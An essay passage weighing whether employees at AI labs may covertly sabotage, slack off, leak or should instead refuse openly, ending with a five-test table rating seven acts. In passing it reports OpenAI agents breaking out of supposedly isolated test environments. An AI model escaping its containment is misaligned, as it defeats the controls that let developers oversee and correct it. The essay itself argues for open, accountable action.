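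OpenAI's broken promises are a good reason to feel less loyal to its leaders, and the critic who described the unwritten clause conceded that this point was legitimate. But the broken promises justify ending the bargain more easily than they justify pretending to keep it while collecting a salary. They also don't excuse deceiving colleagues who rely on a code review, or blaming a former colleague for someone else's neglect, since those colleagues may not have broken any promises.

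An employee who resigns may be replaced by someone less worried. *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff to quit, but one commenter advised them for this reason to stay and press for a pause when the moment came, even though the commenter put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent. However, a manager is unlikely to take advice about a pause from someone known for careless work.

One reader of *OpenAI employees* had once considered taking a job at OpenAI and deliberately doing it badly, and found it a close decision. The same reader thought it would be far worse to join in good faith and later turn against the company in secret. Anyone who had trusted such a person would have to wonder whether that person would betray them too.

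The readers also disagreed about whether the plan would make AI safer. Some feared that weakening OpenAI would let Google DeepMind or xAI, which they trusted no more, reach superintelligence first. Another compared the companies to runners and said that removing two of the three fastest would make the race take longer. That is plausible, but it assumes that careless work slows a company down without making its products more dangerous. An employee might ignore a bug in the system that keeps a model contained. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of supposedly isolated test environments. There is no sign that disaffected staff were involved, but the incident showed how much can depend on ordinary engineering. One commenter called deliberately poor work on AI alignment one of the worst things an employee could do.

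Some readers took a middle position and mentioned strikes. Workers can stop working, or "work to rule", which means doing only what the contract requires. One commenter thought this was probably right if an employer was evil, but objected to hidden flaws in software or schemes to get competent people fired. The commenter would also allow the tricks in an American intelligence manual on how office workers can slow an organisation down without telling outright lies. Allowing those tricks goes too far, because someone can thoroughly deceive an employer without saying anything false.

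Openly refusing a task avoids the deceit. An employee can tell a manager, "I won't work on the military contract", and accept reassignment or dismissal. Colleagues then know which work still needs doing and can decide whether to refuse too. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a conscientious objector, who tells the army that he refuses to fight, and a draft dodger, who disappears. The LessWrong writer imagined a dismissed employee proudly saying, "I was fired for refusing to work on unethical projects", which only someone who had refused openly could say truthfully.

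A company can easily replace one person who refuses, but would find it harder to replace several hundred. Google gave up Project Maven after thousands of its staff objected openly. Employees who secretly slack off can't build that kind of pressure, because they can't recruit anyone without revealing what they are doing.

### Five tests applied to seven acts

The arguments above suggest five questions for an insider. Is the act open, or will the insider at least take responsibility for it soon afterwards? Have lawful routes failed, or would they clearly be useless? Do the likely benefits greatly exceed the risks to other people? Can others undo the act if it turns out to be a mistake? Can someone question the insider and, if necessary, punish them?

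A resignation or an open refusal passes the tests easily, and a careful leak can pass. Secretly bad work, sabotage and spying fail most of them, so they could be right only if the insider knew far more than anyone now knows about extinction from AI. The emergency shutdown in the table is an invented case in which the facts are extreme and nearly certain, and even there the insider has no reason to hide what happened.

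| Act | Openness | Last resort | Proportion | Reversibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning and warning the public, as Jacob Coxon did | Yes | Not needed, since it is lawful | Low risk to others if the warning is honest | The speaker can correct a mistake | The public can question the speaker |
| Openly refusing a task | Yes | The employee should object to a manager first | Affects only the refused work | The employee can start work again | The employer can respond |
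| Giving edited evidence of wrongdoing to a newspaper, as Ellsberg did | Secret at first, then open | Needed, unless lawful routes are clearly useless | Depends on the evidence and the editing | Nobody can recall published secrets | Courts and the public can judge the leaker |
| Secretly working badly | No | Fails, since the employee can refuse or resign | Unknown, and may weaken safety | Only if someone finds the faults | The employee avoids it, and may let others take the blame |
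| Secretly sabotaging a model or its safeguards | No | Fails while anyone else could still act | Depends on guesses the insider can't check | Uncertain, since the damage may spread | None unless someone discovers it |
| Passing secrets to a rival state, as Hall did | No | Fails if the insider has not tried to warn anyone | May speed up an arms race | No | The insider tries to escape it |
| Shutting down a machine that is visibly about to cause mass death, then reporting it | Yes | Passes if only minutes remain | A lost day of work against many lives | Staff can restart the machine | Others can examine the evidence at once |
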